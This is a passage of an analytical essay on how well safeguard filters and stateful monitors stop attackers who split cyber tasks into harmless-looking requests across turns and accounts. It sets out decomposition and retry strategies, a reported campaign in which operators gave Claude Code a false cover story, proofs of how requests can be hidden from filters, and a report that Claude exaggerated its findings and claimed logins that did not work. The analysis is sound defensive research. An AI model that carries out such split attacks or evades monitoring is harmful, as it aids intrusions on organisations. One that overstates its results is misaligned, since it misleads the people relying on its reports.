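They also tested how easily a classifier could spot the requests. They measured the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an open classifier made by Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split requests. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Because so few users are attackers, a classifier that misranks about a quarter of these pairs would be a poor basis for blocking anyone.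 Brown and colleagues did better with a stateful defence, which judges a user's requests together.

None of these success rates was measured against a current cyber filter. The biology questions each have a single correct answer, and the code in the earlier experiment was a script or a small program. These experiments didn't test how well splitting works on a long intrusion, and the best evidence on that comes from real attackers.

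### Splitting in practice

Brown and colleagues describe a fraud in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so no single request revealed the fraud, and the provider had to compare many conversations to detect it.

The best-known cyber case involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The operators gave Claude small technical tasks that looked routine in isolation, and told it that it was working for a security company on a defensive test. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each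 campaign.

That cover story makes the case hard to classify. Lying about the purpose of a request is a common part of jailbreaks, and the report doesn't show whether splitting the task would have worked without the lie. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and banned the accounts.

Security researchers outside the company doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic published no technical traces that others could use to check its account, and only Anthropic could read the conversations. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results. Even if accurate, the 80 to 90% figure is a poor measure of uplift, because a model can carry out most of the steps in an attack while people supply most of the judgement, and a skilled group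 might have done the same steps more slowly with ordinary tools.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Besides discussing mosaic prompts, *LLM Censorship* contains two proofs that filtering must fail even for a single request. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in some particular way. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a piece of code is malicious.

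The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also assumes that a filter must classify every program correctly, but a real filter can block anything it can't classify. Antivirus software faces the same practical problem and is still worth having, though it is imperfect.

Their other proof covers the case where a user can have the model encode its answer with a reversible rule the filter doesn't know. Any innocent-looking output might then be a prohibited one in disguise, so a filter that must catch every disguise has to block all outputs or none. But the proof assumes the filter reads only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't cover filters that combine several sources of information, and that they did not consider filters that read the model's internal state. OpenAI's filter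 for GPT-5.6 does both.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent proof that deals with prompts. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographically seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up. In the proof, an attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random variation of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or even tell the prompt from an innocent one.

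The proof shows that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues construct one that checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and they admit that this may be contrived. The proof does not imply that GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 would behave this way, but it rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model. Ball and colleagues defend the value of such results by citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a weakness that had once looked purely theoretical.

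The proof also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to its internals. The first assumption is realistic because developers want filters that take little compute to run. The second fits an outsider who doesn't trust the model, but a company filtering its own model can access the internals. Activation classifiers take little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. If the model decodes a hidden request, traces of the request should appear in those activations, though a classifier might still fail to recognise them.

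Ball and colleagues can drop the assumption that the filter's strength is limited, but only by letting the model cooperate with the attacker, for instance through a shared secret key. They also prove that some models could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. That result matters where harm is hard to recognise, and they note that outputs are easy to filter when harm is easy to recognise. In cybersecurity, the harder problem is usually determining whether the user has permission, and more computing power would not help with that.

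### Whether a long attack needs many bypasses

OpenAI expects the effort an attack takes to grow exponentially with the number of turns if each turn needs its own jailbreak, and expects the model to perform worse. The table shows the chance of getting through every turn if each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success.

| Attempts allowed per turn | Chance of passing one turn | Chance of passing all 50 | Chance of passing all 200 |
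|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 99% | 60% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

The filter misses nine requests in ten, but it still stops nearly every 50-turn attack if the attacker gets only one attempt per turn. One retry per turn raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to about 60%, and a second retry raises it to 95%. A jailbreak that worked 99.9% of the time on the first attempt would also give the attacker a 95% chance.

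The average number of requests an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of turns only if a block sends him back to the beginning. In that case, going from 50 turns to 100 raises the average from about 1,900 requests to about 376,000. If he can repeat the blocked turn, the average only doubles. Banning his account has an effect somewhere in between, because he loses access and the current conversation but keeps any code he has already received.

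These figures also hold only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If nine attackers in ten have a method that works on every turn and the tenth has one that never works, the average success rate per turn is still 90%, but the chance of completing 50 turns rises from 0.5% to 90%. A universal jailbreak, such as those the UK testers found, produces this kind of dependence.

Dependence can also help the defender. If a task has 45 turns that always pass and five that the filter always blocks, the average pass rate is again 90%, but retrying will never complete the task. Retrying can get past erratic mistakes but achieves little when the filter has correctly identified what the user wants. A block can also make the next one more likely, because OpenAI may move a suspicious account to stricter settings.

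Decomposition weakens OpenAI's argument in another way. OpenAI assumes that every turn needs a jailbreak, but much of the work in an attack may be ordinary programming that the policy allows. If the attacker needs a bypass for only three of the 50 turns, his chance of completing the task without any retries is 73%. A developer estimating how much protection a task's length provides should therefore count only the prohibited steps that an attacker can't replace or take to another model.

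### Which tasks resist splitting

A task is hard to split when each step depends on everything that came before. Someone trying to get an exploit to work on a particular system has to tell the model what the system is, what he has tried and how it failed. The more of this he includes, the clearer the purpose of his request, but the model has less information to use if he leaves it out. Software made of standard components is much easier to split, because a programmer can describe each component without mentioning the others.

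Splitting also fails when the hard part of the task is the harmful part. The method Jones and colleagues tested works only if the strong model will provide the difficult piece. If the hard part is turning an obscure flaw into a working exploit, the filter may block that step, and a weak model won't be able to do it. Related harmless examples might help the weak model a little, as they did with the hacking scripts, but most attempts at those scripts still failed.

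Finally, someone has to split the task and assemble the pieces. For one program, that may take a patient person an afternoon. An attack on thousands of systems would require automation, and the software would have to be reasonably capable to divide the work, check the pieces and recover from mistakes. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards to prevent a few catastrophic scenarios, such as an intrusion into international banking systems, and to stop moderately skilled people and small groups from attacking many weak targets at once. Such a group might struggle to build software that can do this. If Anthropic's account is right, GTG-1002 ran a long operation as a series of small tasks, but it was well resourced and still needed people to check the results.

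## Tracking patterns across requests and accounts

The natural answer to decomposition is to evaluate requests together. A *stateful* defence does this by evaluating each request alongside earlier ones, while a *stateless* defence evaluates each request alone. The earlier requests can come from the same conversation, the same account, or every user of the service. Using more of them helps against attackers who spread their work widely, but it also brings in more honest requests that can look like part of an attack.

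### Within a conversation

A sequential monitor checks each new request to a model together with the earlier ones in the conversation. This can reveal a forbidden task that has been split into smaller requests, just as a tutor who remembers that a pupil asked for 7 times 8 can recognise the forbidden homework problem when the pupil asks for 56 plus 14. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025.

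Monitoring one conversation at a time works well as long as the attacker stays in one conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt hard exercises from hacking competitions. When an agent split an exercise into steps but did them all in one conversation, the monitor caught nearly every attempt, with a modest false-positive rate. When a supervising model gave the steps to separate helpers, each with its own conversation, the same monitor caught about 20%. The supervisor, an open-weight model, solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved 37 to 40% of them by directing helpers that ran on the stronger GPT-5.2.

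False positives can also be a problem. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that was modelled on the 2025 design and read a fixed window of recent requests. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest requests. But the test stream mixed anonymous requests from many users, so the window probably held mostly requests from unrelated users. A monitor that reads one person's conversation might do much better.

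### Within an account

An account's history covers conversations on different days, so opening a new chat no longer helps the attacker. Brown and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments showed how well splitting worked against GPT-5, first tried a monitor that read a window of a user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It did well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of the window.

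They then built a buffer that keeps the 30 requests a classifier has scored as most harmful, however old they are. A second model reads the 30 together and labels the user as harmful or benign. They tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each, again measuring how often the system ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The buffer raised this figure only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the second model was a fine-tuned version of the small classifier Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was the much larger Llama 3 70B. Recognising a pattern across 30 requests seems to require a fairly capable model.

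Mixing in harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. One likely reason is that the buffer also collects honest users' most suspicious-looking requests, and someone who has asked 400 questions will usually have asked a few that look odd out of context.

### What happens to a flagged account

A developer that tracks accounts can do more than allow or block a request. OpenAI, for example, can review a risky account, ban it, or move it to GPT-6 Astra's stricter setting. An attacker who triggers the filter a few times may therefore lose access to harmless-looking pieces of an attack that other users can still get.

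Several blocks on one account are also much better evidence of misuse than one. Suppose that 100,000 accounts send 20 cyber requests each and that 100 of the accounts belong to attackers. The filter blocks 80% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. If the developer reviewed every account with at least one block, it would review about 18,200 honest accounts to find the 100 attackers. If it waited for three blocks, it would review only about 100 honest accounts and still find nearly all the attackers.

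That calculation unrealistically assumes that the filter's errors fall evenly on honest users. Suppose instead that 1% of the honest accounts belong to security professionals and that the filter blocks a fifth of their requests. About 790 of these professionals' 999 accounts would reach three blocks. Only one in ten reviewed accounts would belong to an attacker, and most of the others would belong to security professionals. An attacker who splits his task well might never reach three blocks, because most of his requests would be ones the filter correctly allows.

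An account can also represent many people. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models sends all its customers' requests through its own account, so a ban would cut off every customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person. But the company assigns these identifiers, so they are only as reliable as the company. An attacker with a company account could invent a new identifier for each piece of his task, although OpenAI could still connect the pieces through the account.

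### Across accounts

Someone who expects his account to be watched can use several, but Brown and colleagues point out that he then has to keep opening accounts, perhaps with new payment details each time, and that switching between them may itself look unusual. If he manages it, the developer has to look for related requests across all its users.

Comparing every new request with every old one would be too slow, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues group similar conversations as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives the new request a suspicion score. The system then turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assigns it to the nearest group or starts a new one. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from. If their total score is high enough, or if the new request is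 suspicious on its own, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

They hid attacks in a stream of ordinary coding and web tasks and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its requests:

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations wrongly blocked |
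|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped at both levels, but both monitors did worse as honest traffic increased. A real service has far more than 100 honest conversations for each malicious one. The false-positive rates are also high for a product. At 1.47% per conversation, a user with 50 conversations a month would have about an even chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that month, if the errors were independent.

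Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months with full access to its workings. They found that rewording could spread an attack across neighbouring groups, so the final version checks several related groups at once. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants, which resemble each other even when they come from different accounts. This may be the more useful result for an AI developer, because it makes both searching for a jailbreak and using one riskier.

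TwinGate, built by Sun, Li and colleagues, uses the content of requests and ignores which accounts sent them. It makes two embeddings of each request. One reflects ordinary meaning, and if a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. The other comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. If this embedding is very close to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks the new one. The first piece of a task normally gets through because it has nothing to match. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average.

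The developers trained and tested TwinGate on parts of a collection of 3.62 million requests. The collection included pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless ones, all split by the same models, and about 600,000 unrelated requests. On tasks left out of training, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of honest requests. An automated attacker that adapted to refusals succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time with TwinGate. An attacker with an exact copy of TwinGate's parameters succeeded 18% of the time.

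These figures are much better than the clustering monitor's, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. In both tests, the honest requests came mostly from people doing something else, such as ordinary programming or asking general questions, so neither measured whether the system could distinguish an attacker from an honest user who wants the same piece of code, which is the usual difficulty in cybersecurity.

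### Identical logs, different harm

Two of TwinGate's five developers went on to study that difficulty with other colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* contains the requests that a service can connect, for instance through an account, a payment method or their timing. An *access coalition* is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. The harm depends on the coalition, but the service can observe only the linkable groups, and the two may not match. A family that shares an account is one linkable group but may be several coalitions, while an attacker with three unconnected accounts is one coalition with three linkable groups.

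One account might ask an online tutor what 7 times 8 is, and another might ask what 56 plus 14 is. The accounts might belong to two children practising arithmetic, or to one pupil using both to solve a homework problem. The tutor's records are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them leads to the same decisions. Answering both questions gives the pupil his solution, but refusing one may turn away a child who only wanted to practise.

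Further analysis of the same requests doesn't help a developer tell who will combine the answers. Activations, draft answers and classifier scores can help the developer recognise what a request provides, but they all derive from the requests, so they would be the same in both cases.

Real logs can differ, because an attacker may reuse a phrase, a payment card or a working pattern, and the defender in this analysis may use all of these clues. The argument applies when the attacker leaves no clues that distinguish him from honest users. The developer then has to decide how many honest users it is willing to block.

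### The best a defender can do with one attempt

Suppose an attacker's task needs four pieces, and honest users ask for each piece equally often. The attacker gets one attempt per piece, and his requests look the same as theirs. The developer is willing to block at most 1% of the honest requests for these pieces.

If the filter blocks 1% of the requests for each piece, each of the attacker's four requests has a 1% chance of being blocked. All four get through with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%. The developer can do very slightly better by blocking 4% of the requests for one piece and none for the others, which is still 1% overall. The attacker then succeeds 96% of the time. No rule can do better, because the chance that at least one of the four requests is blocked cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 4%.

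Sun and colleagues prove the general version:

lowest possible attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Here *B* is the number of honest requests the developer is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Refusing a task's least requested piece stops the task while blocking the fewest honest requests, so *D* is the sum of the honest requests for the least requested piece of each task. With 100 honest requests for each of the four pieces, *D* is 100, a 1% limit makes *B* equal to 4, and the formula again gives 96%.

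The result depends on how evenly honest users spread their requests across the pieces. If only 1% of honest requests were for a particular piece, the developer could refuse that piece to everyone and stop the attack completely within the 1% limit. In the dataset that Sun and colleagues built, the least requested pieces account for 17.5% of honest requests, so the developer can at best reduce attack success to about 94% at the 1% limit.

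The effectiveness of tracking also depends on which accounts honest requests come from. If the same few honest accounts repeatedly ask for a piece while the attacker always uses a new account, the developer can allow the familiar accounts and block the unfamiliar one. In the most favourable arrangement in the dataset, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests. But many honest people also open new accounts. Across 800 randomly generated ways of grouping the honest users, a rule of this kind, limited to blocking 1% of honest requests, let a median of 80% of attacks through.

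### Why retries make it worse

An attacker whose request fails can try again from a new identity or with different wording. To stop him, the filter has to block every attempt at some piece, and honest users who need that piece will also retry and get blocked again. The 1% allowance therefore runs out sooner. If *b* is the share of honest requests the developer may block, *s* is the share of honest demand for the piece it chooses to refuse, and *R* is the number of attempts, the lowest attack success becomes:

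1 − *b* / (*s* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *b*))

In the four-piece example, *b* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.25. Attack success rises from 96% with one attempt to 98% with two and about 99.2% with five. In the favourable arrangement, where familiar accounts had made a complete defence possible, attack success rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this increase arises because the formula counts every failed attempt, so an honest user who fails five times counts as five blocks. If the developer instead counted honest users who never get an answer, extra attempts would not change the result, and the four-piece figure would stay at 96%. That measure may be fairer for someone who cares more about lost work than interruptions.

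Retries do more damage when the attacker learns from them. He learns something from each answer or refusal about which wordings and identities get through, but the developer can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. When Sun and colleagues gave a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm only the record of which requests were answered or refused, it reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed his approach. With enough attempts, success approaches certainty unless the developer blocks some necessary piece in every form, which requires refusing it to honest users as well.

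### The test on 91 tasks

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic cyber programming tasks. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and a local model with its refusals removed could not complete it alone. The local model also had to be able to split the task into requests that a protected model would answer, and the assembled program had to pass automated tests. The main set contains 91 tasks split into 365 pieces, about four per task. They matched these with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and checked that the answer to each passed the same test as the answer to the attacker's request.

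To count as usable, a policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten policies tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded one of these limits. The ten included having no defence and a privileged policy with a perfect record of which piece each request provides. The table shows selected results for task families new to the defences, with one attempt per piece. The last row is a reference point and is not one of the ten policies.

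| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier that judges each request alone | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests, read by a judge | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect record of pieces, all users together | 0% | 25.5% |
| Perfect record of pieces, each identity separately | 100% | 0% |
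| Monitor told who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

On these families, every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt. In tests that allowed retries and included many legitimate requests for the same pieces, every attack succeeded within two attempts.

The results for the adapted monitors are weak evidence about the original systems. Several of the monitors, including the clustering one, relied on a very small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost all the matched requests, those characters were background text and the question came later. TwinGate's input was also cut short. It still blocked nothing after the researchers fixed this, but they had not retrained it for the new tasks. Better versions might recognise the pieces more reliably.

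The rows with a perfect record are more convincing because they contain no recognition errors. The policy blocks nobody when it keeps a separate record for each identity, because no record ever contains a complete task. If all users share one record, it fills up with pieces that unrelated people requested, and the policy blocks a quarter of honest requests. Only the monitor with information about who combines the answers avoids both problems, and no service has that information.

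### How far the assumptions hold

In the test with the most demand from honest users, an average attack took about 3.5 requests, each from a new identity. At $20 per identity, that attack would cost $70, which would deter hardly anyone. An intrusion with 500 requests, each from a new identity, would cost $10,000 and take a good deal of work. It is therefore reasonable to assume that identities are free for a small program, but less so for a long operation. Real groups also make mistakes. Anthropic uncovered the GTG-1002 campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, although it has not said how the group spread its work over accounts.

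Sun and colleagues also chose tasks that split cleanly into pieces. Of the 491 tasks they screened, they dropped 229 because a piece or the assembled program didn't work. The rest needed two to six pieces that a computer could test separately. Their results therefore describe tasks that an attacker can split, and don't show how many real attacks can be split this way.

Monitors also did better when few honest users asked for the same pieces as the attacker. When each of the attacker's requests had only one matched honest request, the best policy within the limits let about 40% of attacks through on the first attempt. This rose to 84% with five matched requests. Stateful monitoring is therefore more promising for unusual work than for common programming tasks.

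The proofs do not cover evidence of what happens after the model answers. An agent that works on a live system leaves a record of the commands it ran and the machines it contacted. If five apparently unrelated accounts direct agents at one hospital's network in the same week, the developer can connect them through a shared target that five ordinary programmers would not have. Sun and colleagues agree that their result does not cover trusted evidence of this kind. The developer lacks this evidence when an attacker asks only for code and runs it on his own computers.

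A developer can also make retries less informative. If it reviews an account days later instead of blocking a request immediately, the attacker can't easily tell which request gave him away, but he keeps everything he received in the meantime.

### The cost in privacy

Nearly all of these improvements require the developer to keep or connect more information about its users. A monitor can't match a request to one it has deleted. On one graphics processor, TwinGate can store about six million requests, so at 1,000 requests a second its memory would fill up in 100 minutes. Sun, Li and colleagues note that storing everything indefinitely would also violate privacy principles. By merging similar entries, they kept TwinGate nearly as accurate with room for only a quarter of the traffic, even against attackers who spaced their requests as far apart as possible. With room for a tenth, its accuracy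 dropped sharply.

TwinGate stores embeddings rather than readable text, which limits what a reviewer could learn from its memory. The clustering monitor is more intrusive because a language model reads suspicious conversations from several people together. A security team's conversations may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, so the stored record would be valuable to an attacker.

Users can't realistically have a choice about this tracking. When OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6 would behave, it included only users who allow their data to be used for improving models. A misuse monitor with the same rule would miss every attacker who opted out. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible way to link requests. Such a credential could let someone prove they hold only one account without giving their name, but the service would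 have to turn away people who couldn't get one, or leave their requests unlinked.

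## How growing capability changes what a filter protects

A filter can protect less than before even if it works just as well. It withholds the uplift that the model behind it could give an attacker, and that uplift changes whenever a developer releases a stronger model or someone publishes a better one without a filter.

Critics give several reasons to think that filters become less effective as models improve. Permitted answers may do more of an attacker's work, and unfiltered models may get better at splitting tasks and doing the prohibited parts. One bypass may give access to a whole operation instead of one answer. Open-weight models may catch up with what the filter withholds. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

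### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

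AISI's short tasks have become too easy to settle that question. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of those. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what a model can do when it is allowed to process more.

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, are a harder test. One range simulates a weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had also beaten the much better defended network mentioned at the start, which has no planted way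 in.

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. On long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular estimated that each success across its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. However, neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges in the first test, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

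### Permitted answers that do more of the work

A filter's policy describes kinds of work, and a stronger model can do more within each kind. For example, OpenAI lets anyone use GPT-5.6 to help a person who is leading a search for flaws. Asked about the same file, a weak model might notice a missing length check, while a strong one might explain how three small mistakes combine into a serious flaw. The filter would allow both answers, but the second is far more useful to an attacker.

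A stronger model may also need less prompting. OpenAI tested both models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With four tries at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra wrote about a quarter as much text. If ordinary programming shows the same pattern, someone who splits up a task can ask for larger pieces and send fewer requests, so a monitor that links requests has fewer to link. Suppose each request has a 5% chance of drawing attention. Sending 12 requests instead of 50 would then cut an attacker's chance of being noticed from 92% to 46%. But larger pieces also reveal more of the purpose, so the chance per request would probably rise.

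There is little evidence on how much this has reduced protection so far. For work that the policy restricts, the closest figures suggest the opposite. In OpenAI's test of defensive work, Sol completed 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks under ordinary safeguards, while Astra completed only 2.4%, so users without vetted access got less of this work from the stronger model. But OpenAI designed the test to check whether safeguards obstruct defenders, so it provides little evidence about attackers who disguise or split their requests. It also doesn't measure how much more an attacker gets from answers that the policy allows.

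A developer can respond to this kind of erosion by changing what its policy allows. OpenAI says it updated its cyber policy for Astra to better account for what agents can do. If a developer keeps tightening its policy as models improve, attackers may gain nothing and the filter may seem to be holding up, but defenders lose access to work they could previously do without being vetted.

### Unfiltered models as planners and assistants

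Jones and colleagues had a strong model do the hard, harmless part of a task and a weak, unfiltered model do the rest. Such combinations will probably become more dangerous as the unfiltered model improves, because it can do more of the prohibited work.

Their figures for flawed code don't show such a simple pattern. Mixtral was the best of the three weak models when it worked alone but the worst when it edited Claude 3 Opus's code. Llama 2, which was nearly useless alone, did better than Mixtral with the same help. Three models from different families are a poor test of how capability affects the results, so this doesn't refute the mechanism, but it does show that a model that does better alone won't always do better with a stronger model's help.

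Brown and colleagues instead varied the filtered model, in experiments with biology questions. Splitting a question into smaller requests worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could mean that the filter protects less as models improve, but weaker refusals may explain part of the rise, because the newer model also gave the right answer five times as often when asked directly. The success rate was lower again with GPT-5, a later model that refused many of the smaller requests, so how readily a model refused seems to have mattered at least as much as its capability.

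The evidence about planning is stronger. In the tests with hacking exercises, the open-weight supervisor solved none of the exercises alone but over a third of them by directing stronger helpers. A longer attack would need a supervisor that keeps track of what has worked and what to try next, and open-weight models are improving at this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept track of the state of an attack and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, often completed an early stage in the same set of long challenges but solved none of them.

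Irregular tested Kimi K3 working alone, so its result doesn't show how well the model would divide a task among filtered models. Still, the result weakens one obstacle to splitting a large operation, the need for someone capable to plan the work and check the pieces.

If unfiltered models keep improving, attackers will have less reason to combine them with filtered ones. Mixtral could do more alone than the other weak models, and it gained the least from Claude 3 Opus's help. If an unfiltered model could do all of an attacker's tasks, the other model's filter would be irrelevant.

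### What one bypass gives access to

Someone who got past an early chatbot's filter received an answer but still had to carry out the attack, while someone who gets past an agent's filter may be able to have the agent carry out the whole attack. In AISI's December test, the models received only an objective, then formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

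AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results show what each model can do when a filter fails to block a request. Suppose a filter lets through one in every hundred attempts to attack such a network. That attempt would probably fail with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded in the tests, but would probably succeed with either of the newer models. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but its mistake is likely to do much more harm with a newer model.

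The test network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had automated protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

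AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled group might already be able to break into such a network without them. For a group without that skill, $168 is a low price for an attack that requires specialised knowledge of several systems.

An attacker can use a single bypass for a whole operation only if it keeps working. OpenAI's filter checks conversations throughout, so a jailbreak that works on the first message may fail on the hundredth. Some of the universal jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.6 lasted through long tasks, and OpenAI says that Astra is more resistant over long runs. The AISI result is therefore good evidence that a lasting bypass is more useful to an attacker than it used to be, but not that one has become easier to find.

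### When open-weight models catch up

A filter on a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, cannot withhold skills that an attacker can get by downloading an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives AISI's first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match the cyber skills of closed ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

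The models' own safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

AISI gives less weight to the seven-month figure because it is based on only a few ranges. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to closed models than the estimate suggests. However, GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

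Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it gives no sign that the gap has continued to shrink. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models therefore seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, although Epoch AI's two indexes may not be directly comparable.

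A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between easy and hard tasks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that the model completed a simulated network attack in one attempt. But in 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never reached the final stage, which was running code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models, tested without their filters, reached that stage in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 also had no verified successes in Irregular's test with real software and hardware, where Astra later solved 86 challenges. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, was probably the most capable of its kind on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly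 less capable than the strongest closed US models.

A filter therefore withholds little from attackers when it blocks routine security work, since they can get most of that help from an open-weight model, but a great deal when it blocks the hardest exploit development, at least for now. This supports Anthropic's aim of concentrating on flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, although that aim is awkward to enforce.

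### Whether a shorter lag leaves less to protect

A shorter lag means that any particular skill becomes available without a filter sooner. It doesn't follow that the filter has less to protect, because the models behind it are improving too. If time horizons double every *D* months and open-weight models are *L* months behind, the filtered model can handle tasks that are longer by this factor:

lead = 2^(*L*/*D*)

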